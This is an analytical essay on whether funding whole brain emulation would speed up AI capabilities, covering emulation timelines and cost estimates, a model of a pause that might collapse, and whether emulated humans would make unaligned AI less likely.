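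### How the argument developed

People worried about AI risk once mostly favoured emulation. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) describes an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to advanced AI.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, took a much less favourable view. According to Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser's report, they expected brain-inspired AI to arrive before emulation. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built without copying a brain came first, which gave them a strong motive to look for alternatives. But they also thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. For that reason, they tentatively advised against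 accelerating emulation. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected these opinions.

One objection at the time was that a good model of a neuron is about as far from brain-inspired AI as a transistor is from ordinary AI. The usual reply was that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligent systems, and that engineers can learn from the brain how to arrange them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so engineers could copy those first.

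In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of relationship a technology coupling, in which developing one technology tends to produce another, either as a step along the way or as an obvious application. Speeding up a desirable technology is a mistake if the only way to reach it is through a more dangerous one. 80,000 Hours, which adapts its list of considerations from Bostrom's book, says that even if emulation researchers are held back only by their scanners and computers, not by a lack of theory, the data they collect could easily lead to the theory anyway.

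A decade later, the announcement of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) mentioned earlier concerns that the neuroscience behind emulation might make AI more capable without making it safer, and said that no consensus had developed.

### Why partial results would come first

The strongest current version of the argument starts from how science usually progresses. An emulation needs accurate models of neurons, synapses, wiring, chemical signals and several kinds of learning. Researchers will develop these gradually, because some brain areas are easier to reach than others, some processes are faster and easier to observe, and small brains are cheaper to scan than large ones. So for years, and probably decades, they will have partial emulations, which reproduce some of what makes a brain intelligent but not a whole person. A partial emulation need not talk or think,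 so a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.

AI developers don't need to accurately reproduce the parts missing from a brain emulation. Someone trying to copy a person has to find the learning rule that human neurons use, but an AI company can use any rule that works. It could take an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it many times, fill the gaps with machine learning, and train the result on whatever task it likes. The resulting system might be very capable, though it would have little of the character of a human or a mouse.

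If this is right, solving nearly all of the emulation problem could be very good for humanity, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be harmful. Most research programmes that make any progress will end up in that range.

Emulation projects could try to avoid this by working in secret until they finish, or by copying the brain without trying to understand it. But the work would take many years and a great many specialists, and projects like that rarely stay secret. Even without understanding the brain, a team that can copy a whole human one could have copied a patch of cortex some time earlier, and the instruments would be available to others. In practice the team would also need small test models, and machine learning to fill in what the scan missed, and an AI company could use both.

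A project could also emulate only the electrical activity of neurons and leave out the slow changes by which they learn. This would keep AI developers from getting the part that is probably most useful to them. But an emulated person who couldn't form lasting memories might be no more useful than a language model.

Each of these replies is reasonable, but the argument assumes that partial emulations would be useful to AI developers, and nobody has tested this. The fly networks trained in 2025 and 2026 offer little support, since their wiring brought modest benefits at best. But they don't refute the assumption, because they were trained with gradient descent instead of the brain's own learning rules, and proponents think most of the danger comes from those rules.

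### The case for exempting connectomes

Some AI safety researchers accept that a project aiming at a full human emulation would be harmful, but think that a well-chosen connectomics project is worth the risk. They argue that a connectome adds little to what AI developers could already learn about the cortex, the part of the brain most relevant to AI capabilities.

The cortex seems to use a fairly uniform learning algorithm throughout. If so, researchers can look for that algorithm in a small piece of tissue, and thousands of laboratory studies have already examined such pieces. The MICrONS project's map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is public, as are atlases of which genes each type of mouse cortical cell uses. A whole-brain map would mostly provide more copies of a circuit that researchers can already study.

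A connectome is also a snapshot. In principle it might reveal what an animal knows, but language models are already very good at storing and applying knowledge. AI developers would gain more from learning how an animal works out something new, which a single scan doesn't show. By contrast, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a large number of specialised cell groups, many of them poorly studied, that could help explain human motives without revealing how the cortex learns.

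Critics reply that over the past two decades, many people have justified work on AI capabilities by saying it would speed up AI a little and safety a lot. In the critics' view, the results were mostly bad, and funders failed to tell the good projects from the bad ones. The critics therefore want to keep a strong presumption against such projects, even when the specific argument looks sound.

A bad record is a good reason to be sceptical, but it can't replace examining the particular project, because judging by the record alone would rule out almost all published research on AI safety. The specific argument here seems fairly strong. Its weakest point is that a whole-brain project also develops faster microscopes and better tracing software, which would both help a company that wants to compare the same piece of cortex before and after learning in hundreds of animals.

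The disagreement is partly about strategy. People whose main goal is to delay advanced AI will object to even a small acceleration, while people who expect advanced AI to arrive anyway, and want alignment research to be ready, will accept one in return for useful data.

### An estimate in days

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is unusual in putting a number on the acceleration. It asks how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research now. Suppose that AI would otherwise take T years, that neuroscience accounts for a share F of AI progress, and that the world spends N dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. An investment of S dollars is then a share S/(N × T) of all the relevant neuroscience done before AI arrives, and it saves:

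T × F × S/(N × T) = F × S/N years

The central values are 3% for F and 7% for S/N:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

The remaining time T cancels out because a longer wait gives neuroscience more AI progress to contribute to but makes the $100 million a smaller share of total spending. The essay labels its result as days "per year of AI timeline", but 0.8 days is therefore the total effect of spending $100 million once. The acceleration would be 0.8 days per year only if someone spent that much every year.

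The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix containing this calculation, and the essay describes the estimates there as rough. The 3% is based on two kinds of evidence. One is a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. The appendix rates two of them as strongly influenced by neuroscience, five as weakly influenced and 13 as not influenced. On a generous reading, neuroscience gets 20% of the credit over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years, and almost none over the past five.

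The other evidence is that the world spends $2–4 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to computation, about 2% of the $100–200 billion it spends on AI research and development. The argument is that if neuroscience contributed a much larger share of AI progress than this, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. This argument is weakened by the fact that neuroscientists publish most of their results. A company can benefit from them without paying, so its low spending doesn't show that the results are worthless to it. Some investors do think this research is worth funding. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, plans to collect brain data at several scales to find what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's "core algorithm".

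The 3% is an average over very different possibilities. The essay's single most likely value is zero.

### One discovery worth five years

Neuroscience might not contribute to AI in small, steady amounts. It could contribute nothing for a long time and then provide one idea that machine-learning researchers had missed. The essay's alternative calculation assumes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings advanced AI forward by five years:

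0.20 × 5 years = 1 year per decade, or 10%

Using 10% for F instead of 3% raises the effect of $100 million to 2.6 days. That average gives a poor idea of the risk, because the actual effect would be either five years or nothing. The 7% implies that the field would spend about $1.4 billion a year, or $14 billion in a decade. The project is 0.7% of that, so if each dollar is equally likely to lead to the discovery, the project has a 0.14% chance, or about 1 in 700, of making the discovery and losing five years.

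The five years may be too high. If another group would have made the same discovery a year later, the project has brought AI forward by at most one year. And a discovery can't save five years if AI is only three years away. With three years left and a 2% chance of the discovery each year, the total chance is 6%. The discovery would come halfway through on average, so it could save about 1.5 years at most:

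0.06 × 1.5 = 0.09 years

That is 3% of the three years, which happens to be the essay's central value for F. Short AI timelines therefore remove most of the difference between the two models.

### Which inputs matter most

| Assumption | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
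| Low case | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| High case | 10% | 10% | 3.7 days |
| Relevant neuroscience costs $0.5 billion a year | 3% | 20% | 2.2 days |
| Relevant neuroscience costs $4 billion a year | 3% | 2.5% | 0.3 days |
| One discovery worth five years | 10% | 7% | 2.6 days |

The two rows on the cost of neuroscience use figures from elsewhere in the essay. The essay takes the $0.5 billion figure from Zanichelli and colleagues, and notes that Claude thought $2–4 billion more reasonable. The total depends heavily on which fields count as relevant, but even an eightfold difference changes the answer by only about two days.

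A far more important issue is the unstated assumption that a dollar spent on emulation is exactly as useful to AI as an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. According to the by-product argument, emulation is more useful, because ordinary neuroscientists may never try to reproduce the mechanisms that make a brain intelligent, whereas emulation researchers have to. If emulation research were 40 times as useful to AI as average neuroscience, spending $100 million on it would bring AI forward by about a month. Similarly, if one project had a 1% chance of making the five-year discovery, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. There is no good evidence for either the factor of 40 or the 1% chance, but the calculation doesn't rule them out.

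The history of AI isn't enough to determine how much brain scanning would speed it up, because extrapolating from the past assumes that the flow of ideas from neuroscience to AI won't increase. Proponents of the by-product argument expect it to increase as researchers approach a working emulation. They accept that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but say this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far yet.

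MICrONS cost roughly $100 million and did not produce a widely used machine-learning method, which counts against the idea that brain data is reliably useful to AI developers. But one failure is the expected result if the chance of a major discovery is 1 in 700, or even 1 in 20.

The estimate and the by-product argument also address different amounts of money. A $100 million project might produce a mouse connectome. The argument is mainly about programmes that come close to a human emulation, which Schons expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. Applying the same formula to $10 billion gives:

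0.03 × $10 billion ÷ $1.4 billion ≈ 0.21 years, or about 11 weeks

The formula is unreliable at that scale because the programme would cost seven times what the whole field spends in a year. But it shows that one can consistently think that a small grant is harmless and that a full emulation programme would noticeably speed up AI.

### Which research AI developers could use most

A common suggestion is to fund scanners but not neuron models. Emulation needs both, so better scanners would still bring it closer. Evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the way real neurons behave, so an AI company that copied the wiring but used ordinary artificial neurons might gain very little. Good neuron models would remove that obstacle.

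This is probably right about wiring maps, but recordings of brain activity are different because a developer can train an artificial network to imitate them without knowing how neurons work. Language models similarly learn from text without a theory of grammar. Brains contain a lot of knowledge about how to represent images, sounds and plans, so large recordings might give an artificial network a useful head start. A project that spends decades moving from insects to mice to monkeys will have plenty of these recordings long before it scans a human, and people will look for ways to use them.

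| Research | What AI developers could take from it | Likely contribution to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners and tracing software | Cheaper maps for anyone studying the brain's algorithms | Small and indirect |
| Static connectomes | Ideas for the layout of networks | Small, on the evidence from flies |
| Large recordings of activity | Training data for networks that imitate brains | Uncertain, and possible without neuron models |
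| Models of electrical activity | More realistic artificial neurons | Probably small, since ordinary artificial neurons already work well |
| Learning rules | A way to keep learning from few examples | Potentially large |

These ratings are judgements, but both sides of the debate single out learning. A rule that explained how the cortex keeps learning would fill a gap in current AI.

This creates a problem for anyone who wants a useful emulation, because learning rules are also what emulators most lack. A cautious funder could pay for scanning first and postpone the risky work on learning. That would reduce the early contribution to AI but not remove it, because someone would eventually have to do that work. The delay would also make it harder to know whether the scans had captured the right molecules, since the only way to find out is to build a model that learns.

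### Brain research when AI is already far ahead

One response to the whole argument is that it no longer matters, because AI companies are making rapid progress without brain scans. If Schons's five-year estimate and the shortest AI forecasts are right, even a complete mouse connectome would come too late to speed up advanced AI. On short timelines, large scanning projects are therefore less of a concern than work that could produce results quickly, such as experiments on learning rules.

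Proponents of the by-product argument reply that people who want emulations to help manage advanced AI must think a human mind can still do something important that AI can't. If so, they argue, research that puts this ability into a computer will at some stage make part of it available to AI companies. If AI already has every important ability, they accept that the research is harmless but see less reason to want an emulation.

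The dilemma is a strong objection to plans that rely on emulations being cleverer than AI, but a weaker one to wanting emulations because they might be more trustworthy. An emulation could have motives that people understand and still be worse than AI at every technical task, in which case AI companies would have little to gain from copying it.

AI's lead could also make brain data more dangerous. AI systems that already do a growing share of AI research might be much better than people at recognising computational principles in biological data, and could test thousands of candidate learning rules taken from it. Nobody has shown that they can do this, but the possibility is another reason not to rely too heavily on the historical 3%.

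The argument matters most if governments agree to slow AI down. A pause would probably restrict large training runs, which are relatively easy to detect, while theoretical work and small experiments continued. Suppose a pause cut all AI progress that doesn't come from neuroscience by 90%. Progress would fall from 1 to 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.03 = 0.127 of its present rate, and a project worth 0.0021 years of progress at today's pace would then save:

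0.0021 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 0.017 years, or about 6 days

That is nearly eight times its current effect. A pause that exempted brain research could also draw AI developers into that field, where they would look for the same learning rules that emulators need.

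## Forecasting when emulation could arrive and what funding it now would change

If governments paused machine-learned AI, emulation might have time to catch up, depending on how long a human emulation would take to build. Forecasts range from about a year after advanced AI arrives to the end of this century.

### Flies, mice and humans

Schons has published the most detailed recent schedule. He expects an accurate model of a fly's or zebrafish larva's brain three to eight years from early 2026, for about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

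The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. This forecast isn't independent, because it comes from an article about the 2025 report that Schons led, and one of the institute's scientists co-wrote that report.

The human budget looks too low because it is less than the $100 billion that Schons expects the first human connectome alone to cost at today's equipment prices. His dates for mice and humans also depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which he calls speculative. There may be no alternative, since Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not happen until late this century, if at all.

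All of Schons's dates are for generic brains. It is less clear whether these brains would learn. He lists plasticity among the requirements for a viable emulation, but the 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition interprets his endpoint as a brain with fixed synapses. If the essay is right, an emulation that could hold a job would come later than his dates suggest.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses repeated simulation to estimate when emulation could arrive. Each run picks random values for the uncertain inputs, such as the level of detail an emulation needs, the available funding, and progress in scanning, computing and neuroscience, then calculates when emulation becomes possible. An early version of the model gave a median of 2059, with half of the dates between 2047 and 2074. A later version gave a median of 2064. Both versions assume that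 emulation is feasible.

In Sandberg's model, when emulation arrives late, the cause is often a lack of computing power, partly because the early version assumed that computing would approach a minimum price by about 2040. Computing now looks like a smaller obstacle, since six or seven of the largest supercomputers could already do the arithmetic for a fairly detailed human model. But Sandberg was also forecasting something harder than Schons was, a one-to-one model of a scanned brain's functions, presumably including its ability to learn.

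Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has by far the shortest schedule. In March 2026 it was aiming for a full mouse emulation within two years. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) called that timeline "ambitious", which is an understatement. The scientists it interviewed were criticising the fly, but their criticisms are also reasons to doubt the mouse timeline. Alexander Bates of Harvard said Eon had under-delivered and should compare the fly's behaviour with real data. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted enough technical detail for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon said Eon was "not even close" to capturing a fly's whole brain.

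A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and nobody has a complete mouse connectome. The US National Institutes of Health's mouse-scanning programme plans to have the infrastructure for one by 2033, about five years after Eon would need to have finished its emulation.

| Forecast | Brain | Date | Cost | Generic or individual | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Fly or zebrafish larva | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | Generic | Intended, but perhaps limited |
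| Schons | Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Generic | Intended, but perhaps limited |
| Schons | Human | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Tens of billions | Generic | Intended, but perhaps limited |
| Eon Systems | Mouse | Early 2028 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sandberg | Human | Median 2064 | Varies in the model | Copy of a scanned brain | Presumably |
| 2026 essay | Human | Six months to over a year after advanced AI | $10 billion or more | Individual | Yes |

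### Forecasts for advanced AI

Forecasters mostly expect advanced AI much sooner than human emulation. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

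The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. They then extrapolated in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

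Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He also notes that there are many sceptics. Sarma and colleagues review the slowest forecast, which comes from a large survey of AI researchers. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, about when Schons expects a human emulation. But the survey dates from 2023, and its median was already 13 years earlier than the previous year's.

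So unless that survey is right or governments intervene, the practical question is how long emulation would take once advanced AI exists.

### What advanced AI could and couldn't speed up

AI could do most of the work that happens on a computer. It could trace neurons, fit models, and choose experiments better than people do. The remaining steps involve chemistry, living cells and factories:

| Step | What AI could do | What would still take time |
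|---|---|---|
| Working out learning rules | Choose the experiments and fit the rules | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature |
| Preparing tissue | Direct robots | Gels have to set and swell, and stains have to soak in |
| Building microscopes | Improve designs and automate assembly | Suppliers have to make the parts |
| Tracing the wiring | Nearly all of it | Processing the images |
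| Trying the procedure on animals | Analyse the results | Each trial needs a new scan and a working model |

Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a fast design that doesn't exist yet. Finishing in three months would take four times as many. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The 2026 essay estimates that parts for 16,000 would cost $0.8–1.6 billion, which is affordable, but supply chains would have to expand first.

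The laboratory would process the tissue as 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Embedding, softening, expanding and staining one block takes about 34 hours, mostly waiting. At 1.5 hours of hands-on work per block, the labour totals 1.8 million hours, or 900 people working for a year. Robots could replace many of them. Extra rounds of staining would add labour and microscope time.

Some of the essay's calculations for this step are wrong. It gives the width of an expanded block as 16 centimetres, but a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is only 1.6 centimetres across. The 6,500 blocks in preparation at once would therefore fill about 27 litres, not 25 to 30 cubic metres, so laboratory space is less of a problem than the essay suggests. Imaging is a bigger problem, because the essay allows 6.5 hours per block, which is how long LICONN took to image a thousandth of that volume.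 Dividing 16,000 microscope-years by 1.2 million blocks gives almost five days per block.

The steps also have to happen largely in order. Researchers need some working learning rules before a mouse emulation can test anything, and they would want that emulation to work before destroying a human brain. A cautious team might try monkeys as well. Errors that appear slowly would also take a long time to find, because a human emulation running at five times normal speed would need more than two months to simulate one year.

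Combining these steps, the essay estimates that the first human emulation would arrive about six months after advanced AI at the earliest, and more likely after more than a year. The six-month estimate assumes that everything works the first time, computer simulations largely replace experiments on neurons, and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment.

Schons is much less optimistic about what AI could do. He expects it to speed up some steps a great deal, but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of steps that depend on one another. The disagreement is about how much of the work is unavoidable waiting. His human date is about 22 years away. If a share p of that time can't be shortened and AI makes everything else s times faster, the project takes:

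22 × (p + (1 − p)/s) years

Even if the speedup s is enormous, the project takes at least 22p years, where p is the share of the original 22 years that the speedup doesn't affect. Finishing in one year requires p to be below 5%. If p is a quarter, the project takes at least five and a half years. Money can reduce p by paying for more microscopes and parallel experiments, but it can't shorten the time a neuron takes to mature.

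One way around that limit is to simulate synapses molecule by molecule instead of growing neurons. In a 2025 benchmark, simulating ten seconds of activity in one dendritic spine took about 2,400 hours of processor time and covered only one of the chemical pathways involved in learning. A more complete simulation lasting minutes to hours might cost $20,000 to $2 million on graphics chips, compared with $30 to $100 for one laboratory measurement. Because the simulation would record every molecule at every moment, it might replace 10 to 100 measurements, but experiments would still usually be cheaper. AI could change this by finding much more efficient simulation methods.

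More optimistic forecasts give less detail about the biology. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a mailing-list post, cites a forecast of AI-driven technological change and thinks it could be off by many months but not by many years. Molecular nanotechnology could make the essay's limits irrelevant by replacing microscopes, if superhuman AI developed it quickly.

### A pause that might collapse

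Since AI will probably arrive first, the strongest case for speeding up emulation is that the world might pause AI development and need emulations before the pause breaks down. The 2026 essay has a simple model of this. Suppose an emulation takes T months to build after the pause begins, and the pause has a constant rate h of collapsing per month. The chance that it lasts at least t months is e^(−ht). If earlier funding makes the emulation arrive Δ months sooner, it makes a difference only when the pause collapses during those Δ months:

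P = e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

If h is very low, the pause would have lasted long enough anyway. If h is very high, it collapses before either date. To find the value of h at which funding helps most, set the derivative to zero:

Δ × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

The largest possible benefit is therefore about Δ/(eT). With T = 12 months and Δ = 0.3 months, or about nine days:

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

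The 0.3 months comes from multiplying two guesses, how much time all emulation work done before advanced AI would save, and what share of that work $100 million would pay for:

| Years until advanced AI | Other spending on emulation by then | Time saved by the whole field | Share due to $100 million | Time saved by $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
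| 5 | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

The pause is unlikely to have exactly the collapse rate at which funding helps most, so the essay reduces 0.9% to 0.3%. It then guesses that there is a 1% chance of a world in which governments agree on a pause and emulations are useful, and that having them in time would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points:

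0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

On these numbers, $100 million reduces existential risk by three in a million.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The limit of Δ/(eT) holds only if a pause still in force is equally likely to collapse in any month. More generally, the benefit is roughly Δ multiplied by the probability per month that the pause ends around month T. Under a constant collapse rate, that probability can't exceed about 3% per month when T is 12. But a treaty might have an expiry date or a scheduled vote. If the pause is equally likely to end at any time between months 6 and 18, the probability is 8.3% per month and the benefit is 2.5%. If it will probably end within a couple of months of month 12 (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two months), the benefit is 6%. The essay's limit could be several times too low.

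Its estimate of Δ matters even more. The essay argues that AI will redo most earlier work better, and that researchers can't work out the learning rules without nearly human-level AI. But its timetable includes one to three months of waiting for neurons to mature, and researchers could do that waiting in advance. They could measure a million neurons for about $100 million. If that saved even one month out of 12, the benefit would be up to about 3%, ten times the figure the essay uses. However, AI might need different measurements, and data on learning rules are also the data AI developers could use most.

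Another assumption makes the benefit too large. In the model, emulations are useful from the day they first run, but they would need time to do whatever people built them for. If that took a year, T would effectively be 24 months and the maximum benefit would fall to less than 0.5%. The collapse rate might also depend on progress. If emulations were nearly ready, governments might keep a pause going, which would make earlier work matter more, or rivals might abandon the pause for fear of falling behind.

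The timing of the pause may be the biggest problem. A build time of 12 months assumes that superhuman AI does the neuroscience, so the pause would have to start after such AI exists but before it causes a disaster. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, emulation could take decades. With a build time of 20 years, funding that saved one year would help in up to 1.8% of cases:

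12 / (2.718 × 240) ≈ 1.8%

But the pause would need an expected length of about 20 years to reach that figure. An early pause therefore makes today's research more valuable in principle, but it also makes emulations much less likely to arrive in time.

The final result also scales directly with the guess that a useful pause has a 1% chance, so a 10% chance would make the benefit ten times larger. The model is more helpful for showing which assumptions matter than for providing a number to base a grant on.

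### Who works on emulation and who pays

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of their report, claims that everyone focused specifically on emulation would fit in one workshop room. Spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

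Broader funding is uneven. The US National Science Foundation awarded the University of Vermont $19 million for a national neuroscience observatory that will support Davi Bock's three-dimensional brain maps (Flavin, 2026, *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*). But the National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of neuroscience, made 37% fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than in past years, according to The Transmitter's *Funding and policy* page. The Transmitter names the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai as the donors behind Stanford's digital twin project, but they are not paying for an emulation.

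People who favour investing now point out that one funder can make a big difference to such a small field. They want to start with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, because experiments on them could show which biological details an emulation needs before anyone pays for a mouse or human project. The summary of the 2025 report suggests projects at several budgets:

| Budget | Examples |
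|---|---|
| $100,000 | Benchmarks for brain models; a catalogue of missing data |
| $1 million | Labelling about 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue |
| $10 million | Recording and scanning 5 to 20 individual insects |
| $100 million | An insect emulation; a first mouse connectome |
| $1 billion | A mouse emulation |
| $10 billion | An international human project, in a decade or more |

Much of their case doesn't depend on AI timelines. An accurate brain model could help researchers decide which neurons to target when treating mental illness, or test drugs before animal trials. Schons compares the possible returns with those of the Human Genome Project, which by one estimate returned 140 times its cost. That comparison favors emulation, because the genome project had a clear endpoint and reached it. Europe's Human Brain Project is a closer precedent, and it didn't produce a simulated brain.

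If advanced AI arrives within a few years, waiting could also make the same medical research cheaper. That is a better reason to postpone a billion-dollar mouse project than a benchmark or a better set of molecular labels. The 2026 essay, which is sceptical of emulation overall, similarly concludes that of investments of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, only the smallest might be worth funding. It estimates that the $10 million investment would reduce existential risk five times as much per dollar as the $100 million one and 30 times as much as the $1 billion one.

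## Judging whether emulation would make unaligned AI less likely

The 2026 essay's guess that useful emulations would cut existential risk by ten percentage points could be far too high, and emulations might add to the risk. If researchers get a human emulation to work, its effect on risk will depend on how closely it resembles the person it came from and on what its owners do with it.

### Human values

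AI developers have to get human values into their systems, but nobody can precisely define fairness or happiness. Copying a brain avoids this problem because the brain already has those values. Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulation would therefore be fairly safe even without much safety research. Small mistakes in the copy might not matter, since brains cope with small disturbances, and psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies.

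Brains cope with some disturbances much better than others. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how a person thinks. An emulation whose synapses changed by slightly wrong rules might resemble someone who has taken a drug for years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that uploading might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Screening would catch that, but it would be less likely to catch a slow change in the emulation's loyalties. Testers also could not compare the copy with the original, because the scan would have destroyed the original's brain.

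An emulation may also need to be more accurate to keep a person's values than to do useful work. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists this among the replies to the argument from human values. A company could start selling emulated labour as soon as the copies were competent, and would then have less commercial reason to make them more faithful. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that a cruder kind of emulation would probably come before an accurate one and yield a "distorted human-ish mind".

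The first emulations may also be generic, as Schons expects, whereas Eth's argument is about copies of particular people. Eth places a generic brain somewhere between brain-inspired AI and a true emulation. It might well have ordinary human drives, since many are innate, but it would have no past behaviour from which to judge its character.

Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not behave decently if it learned that its owner could pause it, edit it or run a thousand more copies of it. Nobody has seen how people behave in that situation, and many people behave badly in much milder ones.

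Supporters also argue that people understand human minds better than alien ones. That understanding helps most with an unmodified emulation and much less with an altered one. The 2026 essay counters that researchers can already see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have spent far more effort on testing and aligning it. An emulation would narrow this gap, because researchers could record every simulated neuron. But they would still have to interpret the activity, and experience with other people doesn't teach anyone how to identify a plan from neural recordings.

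### Copying trusted people

People who want to reduce AI risk usually try to slow AI down or make alignment researchers more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to upload humans before 2040, describes another option, which is to upload alignment researchers and run them faster. AI companies already hope to automate alignment research with AI. Uploaded researchers would serve the same purpose, and might come with a better guarantee of alignment than language models do.

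In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon illustrated how much time this could provide. The United States developed a nuclear bomb about four years before the next country. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and ran its emulated researchers 1,000 times faster than biological ones, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make its AI safe.

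Present hardware would allow much less than that. At about five times human speed, a four-year lead becomes 20 years, and a six-month lead becomes two and a half years. Experiments that require training a large AI model would take as long as ever.

Limited computing power would also keep the number of emulations small. The 2026 essay uses a published forecast to estimate that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, 1% of the world's chips could run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do about as much work as 100 ordinary researchers, for roughly $7 billion a year in computing. Both ordinary people and AI systems are far cheaper. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would cost around a million times as much for the same task.

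Emulations therefore make sense only for work that needs a particular person. They might check important decisions rather than do the research. But a biological person with good AI tools could do that too, and an emulation running at five times human speed would still be far too slow to follow everything a large group of AI systems was doing. On present hardware, there seems to be little reason to copy a trusted researcher instead of hiring 100 more.

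Distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a large one, might reduce the computing power needed. A distilled network might match the next few seconds of someone's behaviour with little computation, but it is much less clear that it would match how the person's beliefs develop over months. It would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so its owners would lose the main reason for trusting it more than any other AI.

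The choice of whom to copy also matters. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because people would rather upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical, and the choice would attract a lot of public debate. But candidates would have to agree to a procedure that kills them, which rules out most people and may favour unusual ones.

Once emulations competed for ordinary jobs, employers would choose the most profitable ones. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expects most emulations in such a world to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. With less confidence, he also expects them to be more law-abiding and better prepared for disasters. These traits would help with AI safety. However, Eth points out that Hanson's world is far more competitive than the present one, so companies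 might decide they couldn't afford safeguards on new AI. Hanson also assumes that emulation arrives long before other AI of human ability, which no longer looks likely.

### Whether the change would be gradual

A single emulation would add one mind of human ability to the billions that already exist, and as Eth notes, none of those has taken over the world. The first superhuman AI, by contrast, might be much more capable than anyone alive. An emulation would also be hard to improve. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that any change can break something else. A 2011 mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, argues that owners would get more brainpower mainly by running more or faster copies, which would make it hard for any single agent to become dominant quickly.

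A slower change would give governments more time to react. They could also prepare before the first emulation existed, because they already know roughly what people want and how laws affect them. Salamon thinks this could make it easier to avoid an arms race in which developers neglect safety.

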